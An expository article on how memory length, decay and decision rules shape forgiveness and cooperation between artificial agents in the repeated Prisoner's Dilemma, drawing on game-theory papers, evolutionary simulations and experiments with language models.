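# Perfect recall, memory decay and forgiveness in artificial agents

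## What do forgetting and forgiveness mean for an agent in a repeated game?

An artificial agent, here a program that makes choices for a person or a firm, may deal with the same partner hundreds of times. Something will eventually go wrong between them, and whether they keep working together depends partly on what each agent remembers and how it uses that memory.

Suppose two trading agents, A and B, have done business once a week for months. B ships parts and A pays for them. In week 20 a warehouse error stops B's shipment, so A pays for parts that never arrive and doesn't know why. The next week A withholds its payment although B ships as usual, so each agent now has a breach by the other on record. A keeps a complete log, so in week 60 it can read the entry for week 20 as easily as last week's. B's memory fades, and by week 60 it retains almost nothing about the week when A didn't pay.

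B may seem the easier partner. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar idea. In its account, people keep sparse, compressed records and in effect forgive by forgetting, while artificial agents read word-for-word transcripts that never degrade. The paper asks whether an agent with a perfect record is therefore bound to retaliate. Answering that requires a setting in which "forgive" and "forget" have exact and separate meanings.

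### The game

The usual setting is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R = 3. If both defect, each earns the punishment P = 1. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T = 5 and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 0. Robert Axelrod used these values in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s. Studies of language models still use them, including *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026).

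In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 each per round, still less than the 3 from cooperating.

Repetition changes what a player gains by defecting, because a partner can respond. A defection gains 2 points immediately, but each player loses 2 points for every later round the pair spends in mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. How much those later rounds count depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. At δ = 0.99, the value in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a game without a cap on its length would last 100 rounds on average. The open end matters because, as the Stanford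 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Agents also sometimes make moves they didn't intend. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, assume that a player makes the opposite of its intended move with a small probability ε, so an agent that intends to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This is called noise, and B's warehouse slip is an example. The record doesn't show whether a defection was accidental or deliberate. If ε = 0.01 and both agents always intend to cooperate, about one round in fifty contains an accident, and the pair has a 13% chance of getting through 100 rounds without one.

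### Three decision rules

A decision rule turns whatever the agent remembers into its next move. Three of them come up constantly:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.
- Generous tit-for-tat plays like tit-for-tat, except that after a defection it still cooperates with some fixed probability q.

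How large can q be before a partner takes advantage of it? In a very long game there are two obvious ways to try. A partner might defect once and go back to cooperating. That gains 2 points at once, and then with probability 1 − q the retaliation comes and costs 3 (a payoff of 0 in place of 3). It isn't worth doing so long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, which means q can be at most 1/3. Or the partner might defect in every round, which earns 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, on average. That is no better than steady cooperation so long as q is at most 1/2. The tighter limit wins, and generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. The same limits come out of a formula that Molander published in 1985 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. (The entry goes on to give 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula yields a third.)

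### Measuring forgiveness

For an agent in a game, forgiveness is the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected, or P(cooperate | partner defected). This definition doesn't involve feelings, so a person's change of heart towards someone who has wronged them needs a different name.

In the round after a defection, generous tit-for-tat has a forgiveness of 1/3, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a forgiveness of 0. Axelrod nevertheless praised tit-for-tat for being forgiving, meaning that it will cooperate with a partner that has defected in the past, as long as the defection wasn't in the previous round. A second measure, recovery, captures this sense of forgiveness. It is the number of rounds the pair takes to return to mutual cooperation after a defection. If a partner defects once by accident and then always cooperates, tit-for-tat retaliates once and the pair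 recovers two rounds after the accident. With generous tit-for-tat, recovery takes one round a third of the time and two rounds otherwise, and with grim trigger the pair never recovers.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) scores a player's forgiveness from the defections it forgave and from "penalties", times when the player kept defecting after an opponent had defected and then cooperated again. This score combines the player's first response to a defection with its later ones, so it isn't interchangeable with P(cooperate | partner defected).

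Pal and colleagues come closest to measuring the probability directly. They described the previous round to five language models, asked each for its next move, and repeated every question 50 times. When the model had cooperated and its partner had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o never cooperated, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 13 times in 50. When both had defected, Claude cooperated every time and GPT-4o still never did. So an agent's level of forgiveness can be quite different depending on its own last move, which may not be visible in a single figure.

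### What the agent stores

GPT-4o's answers in that experiment match grim trigger, and its prompt contained one past round. Grim trigger is the least forgiving rule in the standard list, but it needs to remember only one round. In Baek and colleagues' version, the agent cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects. Once the agent has defected, its own last move keeps it defecting. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) likewise represents grim trigger, tit-for-tat and several other rules as machines with at most two internal states.

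What an agent remembers is therefore separate from the rule it applies to that memory, though people often confuse the two. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes them. Each player in the model keeps a record, consults it, acts, and updates it. The record limits which rules the player can use, and a player with more memory can use every rule available to a player with less.

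Four kinds of memory store matter for artificial agents. The simplest is the verbatim log, a complete, unaltered record of past moves that the agent can read whenever it makes a decision. For a language model, this usually means the whole history is in the prompt.

A history window keeps the last L rounds and drops the rest. Liu and colleagues used windows from 0 to 80 rounds. Each round counts in full until it is dropped. With L = 10, week 20 counts through A's decision in week 30 but no longer counts in week 31.

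With exponential decay, the loss is gradual. A record of age t has weight λ^t, where λ is a little below 1. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), a simulation of travellers in Toulouse, uses this formula with age in days since the memory was created. At λ = 0.9 per week, a record loses half its weight in about six and a half weeks, and by week 60 the breach from week 20 has about 1.5% of its original weight. The weight never reaches zero unless the designer adds a cut-off.

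The fourth kind, retrieval by score, keeps everything but shows the agent only a selection. The model case is *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulated town of language-model characters. Its program ranks every stored observation by

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

and passes the top of the list to the model. Recency decays exponentially with the time since the program last retrieved the memory, importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns, and relevance measures how close the memory's content is to the present situation. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme. Some designs leave time out altogether. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes one that deletes nothing and ranks purely by similarity of meaning, so that a year-old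 breach competes on equal terms with yesterday's. Forgetting, in what follows, covers any loss of access to a record or of its weight, whichever of these stores brings it about.

### The same store under two rules

In week 21 of the earlier example, A has nineteen good weeks and one failure behind it. Under a strict rule, A cooperates only if its store contains no defection by B. Under a lenient rule, it cooperates if at least 90% of B's remembered moves, by weight, are cooperative. The table gives the recovery time under each rule, in rounds after the failure, assuming B delivers every week from now on and nothing else goes wrong.

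| A's store | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim log | never | 1 |
| History window, L = 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Exponential decay, λ = 0.9 | never, without a cut-off | 3 |

Under the strict rule, the complete log is the worst possible store, and a short window fixes the problem. Under the lenient rule, the complete log works better, because a short window forgets evidence in a partner's favour as well as evidence against it. The log includes the nineteen good weeks, so one failure leaves B at 95% and A carries on as before. In a five-week window, the same failure lowers B to 80%, and A defects until the failure drops out of the window.

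The lenient rule has an obvious weakness, because A will tolerate a partner that builds up a good record and then defects one week in ten indefinitely. That partner averages 3.2 points a round and A averages 2.7.

### Forgetting without forgiving, and the reverse

An agent that has lost every record of its partner treats that partner as a stranger, and its default behaviour towards strangers may not be friendly. Fontana and colleagues list a variant called suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects on the first move and plays ordinary tit-for-tat afterwards. If this agent loses its memory during a period of mutual cooperation, it defects against a partner that has done nothing wrong.

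The same is true of language models. With a window of zero, many of the models that Liu and colleagues tested fell back on defection, with cooperation close to nil in two of the four games. These models had no record of past play, and so no grievance, but they still didn't cooperate. Pal and colleagues saw more cooperation when they told models that it was the first round: four of their five models cooperated in all 50 trials, and Gemini did so in 41. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two teams used mostly different models, and Liu's had to reason at length before choosing while Pal's had to answer with a single letter. Together, the results suggest that a default disposition is specific to a model and a set-up. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to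 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 across 38 games. Those rates are averages over whole games, so they are only a rough guide to how a model treats a stranger.

An agent can also forget an offence without forgiving it when retaliation fills its memory. If A and B answer the failed order with ten rounds of mutual defection, a ten-round window then contains only those defections and no longer includes the original offence.

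Forgiving without forgetting is easier to arrange. An agent with a complete log can play generous tit-for-tat. It can also play gradual tit-for-tat, which keeps a running count of the partner's past offences, punishes each new one for longer, and then cooperates twice to make peace. Information about noise can also lead an agent to forgive. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that an agent which knows its partner sometimes errs may read a lone defection as a mistake and let it pass. By Pal and colleagues' account of that work, GPT-4 refused to cooperate ever again after one defection, but with the same history it was willing to resume cooperating once the prompt mentioned that the partner could make mistakes.

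### Two claims to test

The first claim is that complete logs make agents unforgiving. If an agent follows a fixed, written rule, we can check this by reading the rule. We can't do that for a language model, which produces a move from the record without a written rule, and a longer record may change the rule it effectively follows. Pal and colleagues found a small example. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated when they showed it a single round of mutual cooperation. When they showed it two rounds, it defected if its partner had exploited it in the first, even though both had cooperated in the second. To test whether this happens generally, experiments need to lengthen the record, hold everything else fixed, and measure whether forgiveness falls or recovery slows.

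The second claim is that decay repairs the damage safely. Whether it repairs the damage depends on the agent's default disposition and on what has filled its memory since the offence. The repair may not be safe if the partner can work out when the record of a defection will have faded, because the partner could defect, behave well until then, and defect again.

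## Must an agent that remembers everything be unforgiving?

An agent that remembers everything need not be unforgiving, at least if it follows a written rule. Some rules get harsher as the log grows and others get more forgiving, and an agent with a complete log can use either kind. We can show this without an experiment by imagining one accident and working out what each rule does next.

### The same short memory under three rules

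Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat can all work by remembering only the last round, so any difference in how they handle noise must come from their rules rather than from how much they remember.

Two grim-trigger agents cooperate until one of them defects by accident, which takes about 50 rounds on average. In a game of 100 rounds, they can expect about 43 rounds of mutual cooperation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that they cannot return to cooperation after the accident. Shortening their memory hardly helps. If they recall only the last round, they resume cooperating once both cooperate by accident in the same round, but that takes about 10,000 rounds and the cooperation lasts only about 50. In the long run, this pair cooperates half a percent of the time. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated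 Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls it hopeless to sustain cooperation with a grim-trigger agent under significant noise, whatever the other agent does.

Two tit-for-tat agents do better, though not well. If A defects by accident, B retaliates, A retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. The next accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection, depending on who makes it. Over a long game all four combinations of moves turn up equally often, so each agent averages (R + S + T + P)/4. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same result. With the usual payoffs that is 2.25 points a round, which is what two agents would earn by tossing coins. Less noise doesn't raise the average, because when accidents are rarer, fewer feuds start but each lasts longer, since only another accident can end it. *The Optimal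 Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. The general formula for the most forgiveness, q, that an agent can safely show is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

which gives the familiar limit of 1/3 for the usual payoffs. An accident between two agents that forgive this often leads on average to three rounds in which one of them defects, counting the accident itself. The pair cooperates in about 97% of moves and averages 2.97 points a round.

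Two agents with one round of memory can earn barely more than 1 point a round, 2.25, or nearly 3, depending on the rule they follow.

### One accident in a longer window

The next example keeps the rule fixed and lengthens the memory. Both agents follow a strict rule, defecting if their partner has defected in any of the last L rounds. With L = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and an accident starts the alternating feud. With L = 2 the outcome is worse. The table starts with an accidental defection by A in round 1, after a long spell of cooperation. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the older of the two remembered moves first.

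| Round | What A remembers of B | What B remembers of A | A's move | B's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C C | C C | D (accident) | C |
| 2 | C C | C D | C | D |
| 3 | C D | D C | D | D |
| 4 | D D | C D | D | D |
| 5 | D D | D D | D | D |

In round 3, B is still punishing the accident while A punishes B's retaliation. By round 4 the accident is no longer in B's window, but A's defection in round 3 is. From then on each agent defects because the other does. The same happens with every longer window and with a complete log. To escape mutual defection, the L = 2 pair would need at least four accidental cooperations in quick succession, which would take millions of rounds at 1% noise.

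The strict rule's trouble here comes from what it counts as an offence. All-or-none rules use the same kind of window but look at both agents' moves. They cooperate if the two moves matched in each of the last k rounds, whether both agents cooperated or both defected. After an accident, two all-or-none agents defect together for k rounds and then cooperate again, because those k rounds all matched, so they never get stuck defecting.

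A long memory does reduce their cooperation, because recovery takes k + 1 rounds and a new accident in the meantime starts the count again. The two agents see the same history, so they always intend the same move. Their moves differ only when exactly one of them slips, so they match in about 98% of rounds. The share of rounds in which both intend to cooperate is therefore about 0.98 to the power k, which is 98% for k = 1, 90% for k = 5 and 37% for k = 50.

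Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, also found that longer memories make all-or-none agents harder to coordinate. They added tolerance to the rule, so that an agent overlooks an occasional slip once the pair has coordinated for long enough. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, replaced the window with a running score. Their agent adds a point whenever the moves match, up to a ceiling, and cooperates only when the score is at the ceiling. A mismatch at the ceiling resets the score to zero, but a mismatch during recovery subtracts only one point, so a second accident doesn't undo the whole recovery. The difference between the two rules is greatest when the agents have different settings. All-or-none agents with unequal values of k can end up hardly cooperating,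 while agents with unequal ceilings still cooperate at high rates. This matters when different firms build the agents, since nothing makes the firms choose the same memory length.

A majority rule, under which an agent cooperates if its partner cooperated in more than half of the remembered rounds, is gentler still. With a window of three, a single accident by A leaves two cooperative moves out of three, so B keeps cooperating, A has nothing to retaliate for, and mutual cooperation resumes in the next round. Two accidents in a row by the same agent set off a feud in which the agents take turns defecting for two rounds at a time. At 1% noise, such a feud starts about once in 5,000 rounds. With a window of five, it takes three accidents within five rounds to provoke retaliation, so under this rule a longer memory gives more protection against noise.

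### What a long log costs under the majority rule

The longer record is also slower to change. Suppose a partner cooperates for 20 rounds and then, unprovoked, defects for 30. An agent that counts the full log keeps cooperating through the first 20 defections, because until then the partner has cooperated more often than it has defected. An agent with a ten-round window stops cooperating after 5.

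The agent with the full log is also slower to make peace. Its log contains 20 cooperative moves and 30 defections, so the partner must cooperate 11 times before cooperative moves are a majority again. With the ten-round window, the partner needs to cooperate only 6 times. If both phases had lasted ten times as long, the partner would need 101 cooperative rounds with the full log and still only 6 with the window.

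This is the best argument for forgetting so far, but it depends on the partner being willing to cooperate while the agent keeps defecting. Suppose the partner now returns to the majority rule. With a ten-round window, the partner won't make those six cooperative moves, because the agent's last ten moves were all defections, and the two will keep defecting. The full log is slower to respond, but it lets the pair return to cooperation. The partner will make all eleven moves because the agent has cooperated in 40 of the 50 rounds.

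### Rules that forgive better because they remember more

A longer memory also lets an agent react less to each offence. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out how much less, using a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Their agent counts its partner's defections in the last n rounds. It always cooperates when there are none. When there are k, a partner has no reason to defect so long as the agent's probability of cooperating is at most

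1 − (k/n)(c/b)

When b = 3c, an agent that remembers one round may cooperate at most two-thirds of the time after a defection. An agent that remembers ten rounds may cooperate 97% of the time after a single defection, and must drop to two-thirds only when all ten moves were defections. The penalty for constant defection is the same in both cases, but the longer memory spreads it over ten rounds, so one accidental defection reduces cooperation only slightly.

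In the same paper's evolutionary simulations, though, extra memory raised cooperation for rules that used the order of the partner's moves, but not for rules that only counted those moves. The order of both agents' moves also shows which of them defected first, which a count does not.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, uses that information. Each agent is in either good or bad standing. An agent loses its good standing if it defects without provocation, and regains it by cooperating. An agent in good standing can defect against a partner in bad standing and keep its good standing. Under this strategy, an agent cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner isn't.

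Suppose A defects by accident and falls into bad standing. In the next round, B defects and keeps its good standing, while A cooperates and accepts the punishment. Both are then in good standing, so they cooperate in the following round. Recovery takes two rounds, in which each agent earns 5 points, 1 less than if nothing had gone wrong. Under tit-for-tat, B would also have defected in response, but A would have treated that as a new offence.

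An agent can work out both standings from a complete log of moves, but a short window may leave out moves it needs. If the oldest round in the window is the one in which B retaliated, B looks like the offender. An agent with a short window would have to keep a separate record of the standings to summarize the rounds it has forgotten.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared contrition with generosity. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly with players that had.

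Boerlijst and colleagues showed that contrition copes with a move that goes wrong but not with one that the other side misreads. Suppose B ships the parts and the carrier loses them. B's log shows a delivery, and A's shows a breach. A withholds payment and considers itself justified, B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two keep taking turns defecting as tit-for-tat agents would, at an average of 2.5 points each. Both logs are complete, but they disagree, and remembering more of either one doesn't help. The all-or-none rule with k = 1, better known as Pavlov, corrects both kinds of error, but it keeps going back to cooperation against a partner that always defects.

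Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for a rule that needs neither standings nor chance. They note that random forgiveness isn't a popular idea in public policy. They set three requirements. Two agents using the rule must return to cooperation after a mistake, an agent using it must exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally, and no partner may be able to exploit that agent repeatedly. The second requirement stops unconditional cooperators from spreading through a population and making it vulnerable to defectors. No rule with one round of memory or less meets all three. Of the 65,536 possible rules with two rounds of memory, four do. They differ only in what agents do after both make a mistake in the same round, and only one of the four lets them recover from that too.

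The surviving rule normally plays tit-for-tat. After its own accident, the agent switches to doing the opposite of its partner's last move, until the pair is cooperating again or the partner has defected alone twice in a row. If agent A slips, both A and its partner B defect in the next round, then A cooperates while B defects, and then both cooperate. Recovery takes three rounds, and each agent has defected alone once. Two rounds of memory are enough because A can recognise its own mistake from them, since it would never deliberately defect straight after mutual cooperation. Only A's own accident triggers this conciliatory behaviour, so a partner can't set it off deliberately.

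Researchers have also found promising three-round rules, including CAPRI. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, argue that any rule with a fixed memory length omits people's tendency to forgive a lapse more readily in someone who is generally cooperative. Under their alternative, cumulative reciprocity, an agent counts defections over the whole history, subtracts its own from its partner's, and cooperates as long as the difference is no more than a tolerance Δ.

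With Δ = 1, B ignores A's first accidental defection. If A slips again before B has defected, the difference reaches 2 and B defects once. That defection brings the difference back down to 1, so B cooperates in the next round. A does not retaliate, because it has still defected more often than B, whereas under the strict rule B's retaliation would count as a new offence.

For two such agents with the same tolerance and a noise level of ε, Li and colleagues give the share of moves that are cooperative as

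1 − ε · [2 − 3ε + 2Δ(1 − 2ε)] / [1 − 2ε² + 2Δ(1 − 2ε)]

At 1% noise and Δ = 1 this comes to 98.7%, close to the 99% that two unconditional cooperators would reach. The agent is also hard to exploit, because over a long game its partner earns the same average payoff as the agent, whatever the partner does. Against the earlier partner that cooperates for 20 rounds and then defects for 30, cumulative reciprocity stops cooperating after two hostile rounds and resumes after a single cooperative move by the partner. The majority rule needed 11 such moves with the same complete history, so the delay came from how it adds up the record.

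Cumulative reciprocity doesn't sustain cooperation with every strategy. When it plays Pavlov under noise, all four combinations of moves occur equally often, so the average payoff is 2.25, the same as if both players tossed coins. It may still describe people fairly well. Li and colleagues had 172 people play the game in pairs, half of them with a 10% chance that each decision would be reversed. In the noisy version, cumulative reciprocity was the only one of eight candidate rules that predicted all 20 decisions of a substantial number of players. But the screen showed players how often each side had cooperated so far, which only cumulative reciprocity takes into account, and seeing this may have encouraged them to play that way.

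Hutter puts the full history to a statistical use. His rule asks whether the partner's defections are more frequent than noise alone would explain. If the agent has cooperated N times, the partner has defected in reply M times, and the noise level is p, the rule computes

z = (M − pN) / max{1, √(p(1 − p)N)}

and cooperates unconditionally as long as N is at least 5 and z is below 2. Otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. At 1% noise it forgives 2 defections in the first 100 and 16 in the first 1,000. The permitted rate shrinks towards the noise level as the log grows, so a partner has less and less room to cheat.

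A rule requiring 90% cooperation indefinitely tolerates the partner described earlier, which builds up a good record and then defects one week in ten. Hutter's rule catches a partner that defects at that rate from the start on its third defection, after about 30 rounds. If the partner then cooperates every time, it regains good standing after about 70 more rounds. An agent that could see only ten rounds would find it hard to tell this cheat from an honest partner, because the cheat defects once in every ten rounds and an honest partner also defects exactly once in about 9% of ten-round periods.

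Hutter's rule outscored both generous and contrite tit-for-tat against the 239 strategies in a standard software library, especially under heavy noise. The rule needs either the noise level or an estimate of it based on how often its own moves go wrong. Hutter's program also uses decay when it estimates a partner's current strategy, discounting old moves by 1% a round so that it detects a change sooner.

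Perfect recall therefore doesn't prevent an agent from using a forgiving rule, since it can use every rule open to a forgetful agent. A forgetful agent can't reconstruct a standing or a tally from rounds it has lost, but it can store that summary instead of the moves. Cumulative reciprocity, for example, needs only one number. More memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will do better, though. Schmid and colleagues found that players with more memory earned more against their own kind but often lost to simpler opponents.

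### When retaliation renews the record

With a fading log, as with every other store, A recovered within six weeks under the lenient 90% rule when B failed to ship in week 20 after nineteen good weeks. That result assumed B would keep shipping whatever A did. If B instead has the same kind of store as A and follows the same rule, it reacts when A withholds payment.

| Store, for both agents | Recovery if B always ships | Recovery if B follows the same rule |
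|---|---|---|
| Verbatim log | 1 | 1 |
| History window, L = 5 | 6 | never |
| Exponential decay, λ = 0.9 | 3 | never |

With decay, the failed shipment makes up 11.4% of B's record in week 21, just over the limit, so A doesn't pay. By week 22 the failure has faded to 10.1%, which is under the limit, but B now has A's missed payment on record. That missed payment makes up 11.2% of A's moves by weight, so B holds back the parts. In week 23 each agent finds that defections make up about a fifth of the other's record, and the share keeps growing. The week 20 failure keeps fading as designed, but this no longer makes a difference. The five-week window fails in the same way, because four newer defections are already in it when the original failure drops out in week 26.

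The complete log works here because neither agent starts retaliating. But if B had failed in any of the first eight weeks, the same rule with a complete log would have locked the pair into defection as well.

Slower decay would preserve more memory of the good weeks, making the first retaliation less likely. But once retaliation starts, decay alone can't stop it, because the agents add new defections every week while the old ones fade. To end it, one agent would have to cooperate while its past defections faded from the other's memory, and under the lenient rule neither ever does.

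## Does forgetting help cooperation evolve?

Two agents that follow fixed rules can feud indefinitely, but agents in a larger population can abandon a rule that works badly. Researchers study this with evolutionary simulations in which agents play one another, copy rules that earn high payoffs, and occasionally try new ones. A limit on memory can affect both how well each pair cooperates and which rules survive.

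Some simulations produce the most cooperation when memories are short, and others when they are long. Part of the disagreement arises because some models limit an agent's memory of past rounds, while others limit the number of partners it can keep track of. Several models also leave out reproduction and copying and only compare payoffs.

### Five to ten periods

*Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, 2012) has the clearest result in favour of limited memory. Its agents sit on a network and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent learns how others have behaved from its own games and from its neighbours' experience, but can use only information from its last h interactions. When h is very small, cooperation doesn't emerge in the long run. With a memory of around 5 to 10 periods, the population can become largely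 cooperative. Beyond that, a longer memory reduces cooperation.

An agent that remembers almost nothing probably can't tell a cooperative neighbour from an exploitative one. It is less obvious why a long memory would do harm. *Optimism brings accurate perception in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Görkem and Bingol, 2021) describes a trap that could explain the harm, although its model has no network and no evolution.

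In their simulation, 50 "cooperators" cooperate 90% of the time and 50 "defectors" cooperate 10% of the time. The program keeps picking two agents at random and offering them a game. A cooperator that remembers its partner estimates how likely the partner is to cooperate as

(c + 1)/(c + d + 2)

where c and d are the numbers of times the partner has cooperated and defected. If the estimate isn't above a threshold, the cooperator refuses to play.

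If a cooperator mistakes a defector for a good partner, it keeps playing, sees more defections and corrects its mistake. But if it mistakes a good partner for a defector, it stops playing with that partner and gets no new evidence, so the mistake lasts as long as the record does. With a threshold of 0.5, one unlucky defection in the first game is enough to cause the second mistake.

When agents never forget and rely only on their own experience, cooperators can end up permanently refusing to play with each other. If a cooperator defects by accident with probability e, a partner will refuse it after the first game with probability e, and later, after a run of accidental defections, with about the same probability. At e = 10%, each cooperator ends up refusing a fifth of the other cooperators. Since either side can refuse, 36% of the pairs of cooperators eventually stop playing.

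Forgetting would let these pairs play again, but so would a more lenient threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a partner that defects in the first game gets a second chance, because the estimate is still 1/3. The probability of wrongly refusing a good partner falls from 20% to about 1%. In Görkem and Bingol's simulations, cooperators did best with this threshold whichever records they forgot.

When agents can't refuse to play, a long record can instead keep them retaliating, as it did under the strict rule.

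### Tit-for-tat with a half-life

Hižak, Gotal Dmitrović and Čubrilo (2018), in *The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity*, added memory decay to tit-for-tat. Their agents move around and play a round whenever two of them meet. Half always defect. The other half start by trusting everyone, but they mark any agent that betrays them and defect against it when they meet again.

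At each tick of the simulation's clock, every mark has a probability p of disappearing, which gives it a half-life of ln 2/p. In the main runs the half-life was 800 ticks, so p was slightly less than 0.1%. Agents could hold only a limited number of marks, and in every encounter they incurred a penalty proportional to that limit.

Hižak and colleagues measured how long the forgetful agents took to catch up with the always-defectors in average payoff. An intermediate memory capacity worked best, because agents with too few marks left many defectors unpunished and agents with too many had too much deducted from their payoff for memory. Both the optimal capacity and the time needed to catch up grew with group size. In groups of more than about 160 agents, the forgetful agents never caught up, whatever their capacity.

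The agents did much better when they could pool their marks. When two of them met, both left with every mark that either had made. They then caught up about four times faster in small groups and forty times faster in large ones, even though their penalty for memory was larger.

Hižak and colleagues didn't compare fading marks with permanent ones, so their simulation doesn't show that decay helps. It also couldn't show any benefit from forgiveness, because the model has no noise and only real defectors get marks. Fading frees space for a new mark, but it also gives an old defector another chance to exploit the agent that forgot it. With noise, pooling marks might look worse too, since one mistaken mark could spread through the whole group.

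The agents in this model go back to trusting a partner once its mark has faded. Ordinary tit-for-tat shows how much depends on that. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents each fail to recall the other's last move in 10% of rounds, and noise is 1%. The long-run share of cooperative moves depends on what they do when recall fails:

| When it can't recall, the agent | Share of moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|
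| cooperates | 92% |
| tosses a coin | 50% |
| defects | 8% |

Tit-for-tat agents with perfect recall cooperate 50% of the time on average. If agents cooperate when they forget, they are playing generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after a defection with probability q = 0.1, so feuds end sooner. If they defect when they forget, they start new feuds. If they toss a coin, they both start and end feuds, and average cooperation stays at 50%. The agents forget equally often in all three cases, but cooperation ranges from almost complete to almost absent.

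### Why a longer memory can favour cooperation

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, reached the opposite conclusion from Horvath and colleagues. In their game, each player can cooperate by paying into a common pool, which grows and is then split equally among the group. Players decide whether to pay based on how many times they and the others have cooperated in the last m rounds.

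Stewart and Plotkin looked at rules that cooperate fully when everyone uses them, and calculated what proportion could resist invasion by any rule that doesn't. They did the same for rules that defect when everyone uses them. As memory grew longer, the cooperative rules became more robust relative to the defecting ones.

Their explanation concerns agents that only occasionally depart from what everyone else does. A long memory makes it easier for cooperators to punish a rare defector, who loses a lot as a result. It could also help defectors punish a rare cooperator, but they would defect anyway, so the punishment makes little difference.

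In the two-player game that Stewart and Plotkin simulated, a cooperator pays 1 into the pool, the pool grows to 1.2, and each player receives 0.6. Cooperating therefore costs a player 0.4 and gives its partner 0.6. A simplified example includes only rules that react to the partner's moves, with their probabilities chosen at random.

With one round of memory, an agent following a cooperative rule has one chance to punish a defection. The defector saves 0.4 by defecting and loses 0.6 if the agent retaliates, so the agent must retaliate at least two-thirds of the time to cancel the gain. A third of the random rules retaliate that often.

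With two rounds of memory, the agent has two chances to punish the same defection. This deters a single defection if the two probabilities of retaliation add up to at least two-thirds, which is true of 78% of the rules. The agent must also retaliate at least two-thirds of the time after two defections in a row, or the partner would gain by always defecting. 26% of the rules meet both conditions.

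Defecting rules, conversely, last only if a partner can't gain by cooperating. With one round of memory, a partner's cooperative move can bring one cooperative reply, and the partner doesn't gain as long as that reply comes at most two-thirds of the time. With two rounds, the move can bring two cooperative replies, so their probabilities must add up to no more than two-thirds. The partner must also not gain by cooperating steadily.

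| Rounds remembered | Cooperative rules that hold out against defectors | Defecting rules that hold out against cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 26% | 15% |

As memory lengthens, stable cooperative rules and stable defecting rules both become rarer, but the defecting ones become rarer much faster. With one round of memory, a random search is twice as likely to find a stable defecting rule as a stable cooperative one. With two rounds, it is more likely to find a cooperative one.

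Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve, in a population of ten agents that all began by remembering one round. When agents played in pairs, defecting rules dominated at first. Memories then grew longer, cooperative rules took over, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten agents played in a single group, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common. Punishment is less effective in a large group because any one player's retaliation removes only a small share of the defector's benefit.

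In the paired game, longer memories spread because they were better at replacing unstable rules. They had no advantage against stable cooperative rules, which by definition no invader can beat, whatever its memory. Even when memory carried a large penalty, agents playing in pairs evolved an intermediate amount of it.

Such searches are hard to extend to much longer memories because the number of possible rules grows so quickly. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues dealt with this in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017) by analysing a few selected rules. Glynatsi and colleagues instead searched among rules that depend only on the partner's moves. They started with a population of 100 defectors and tried memories of one, two and three rounds.

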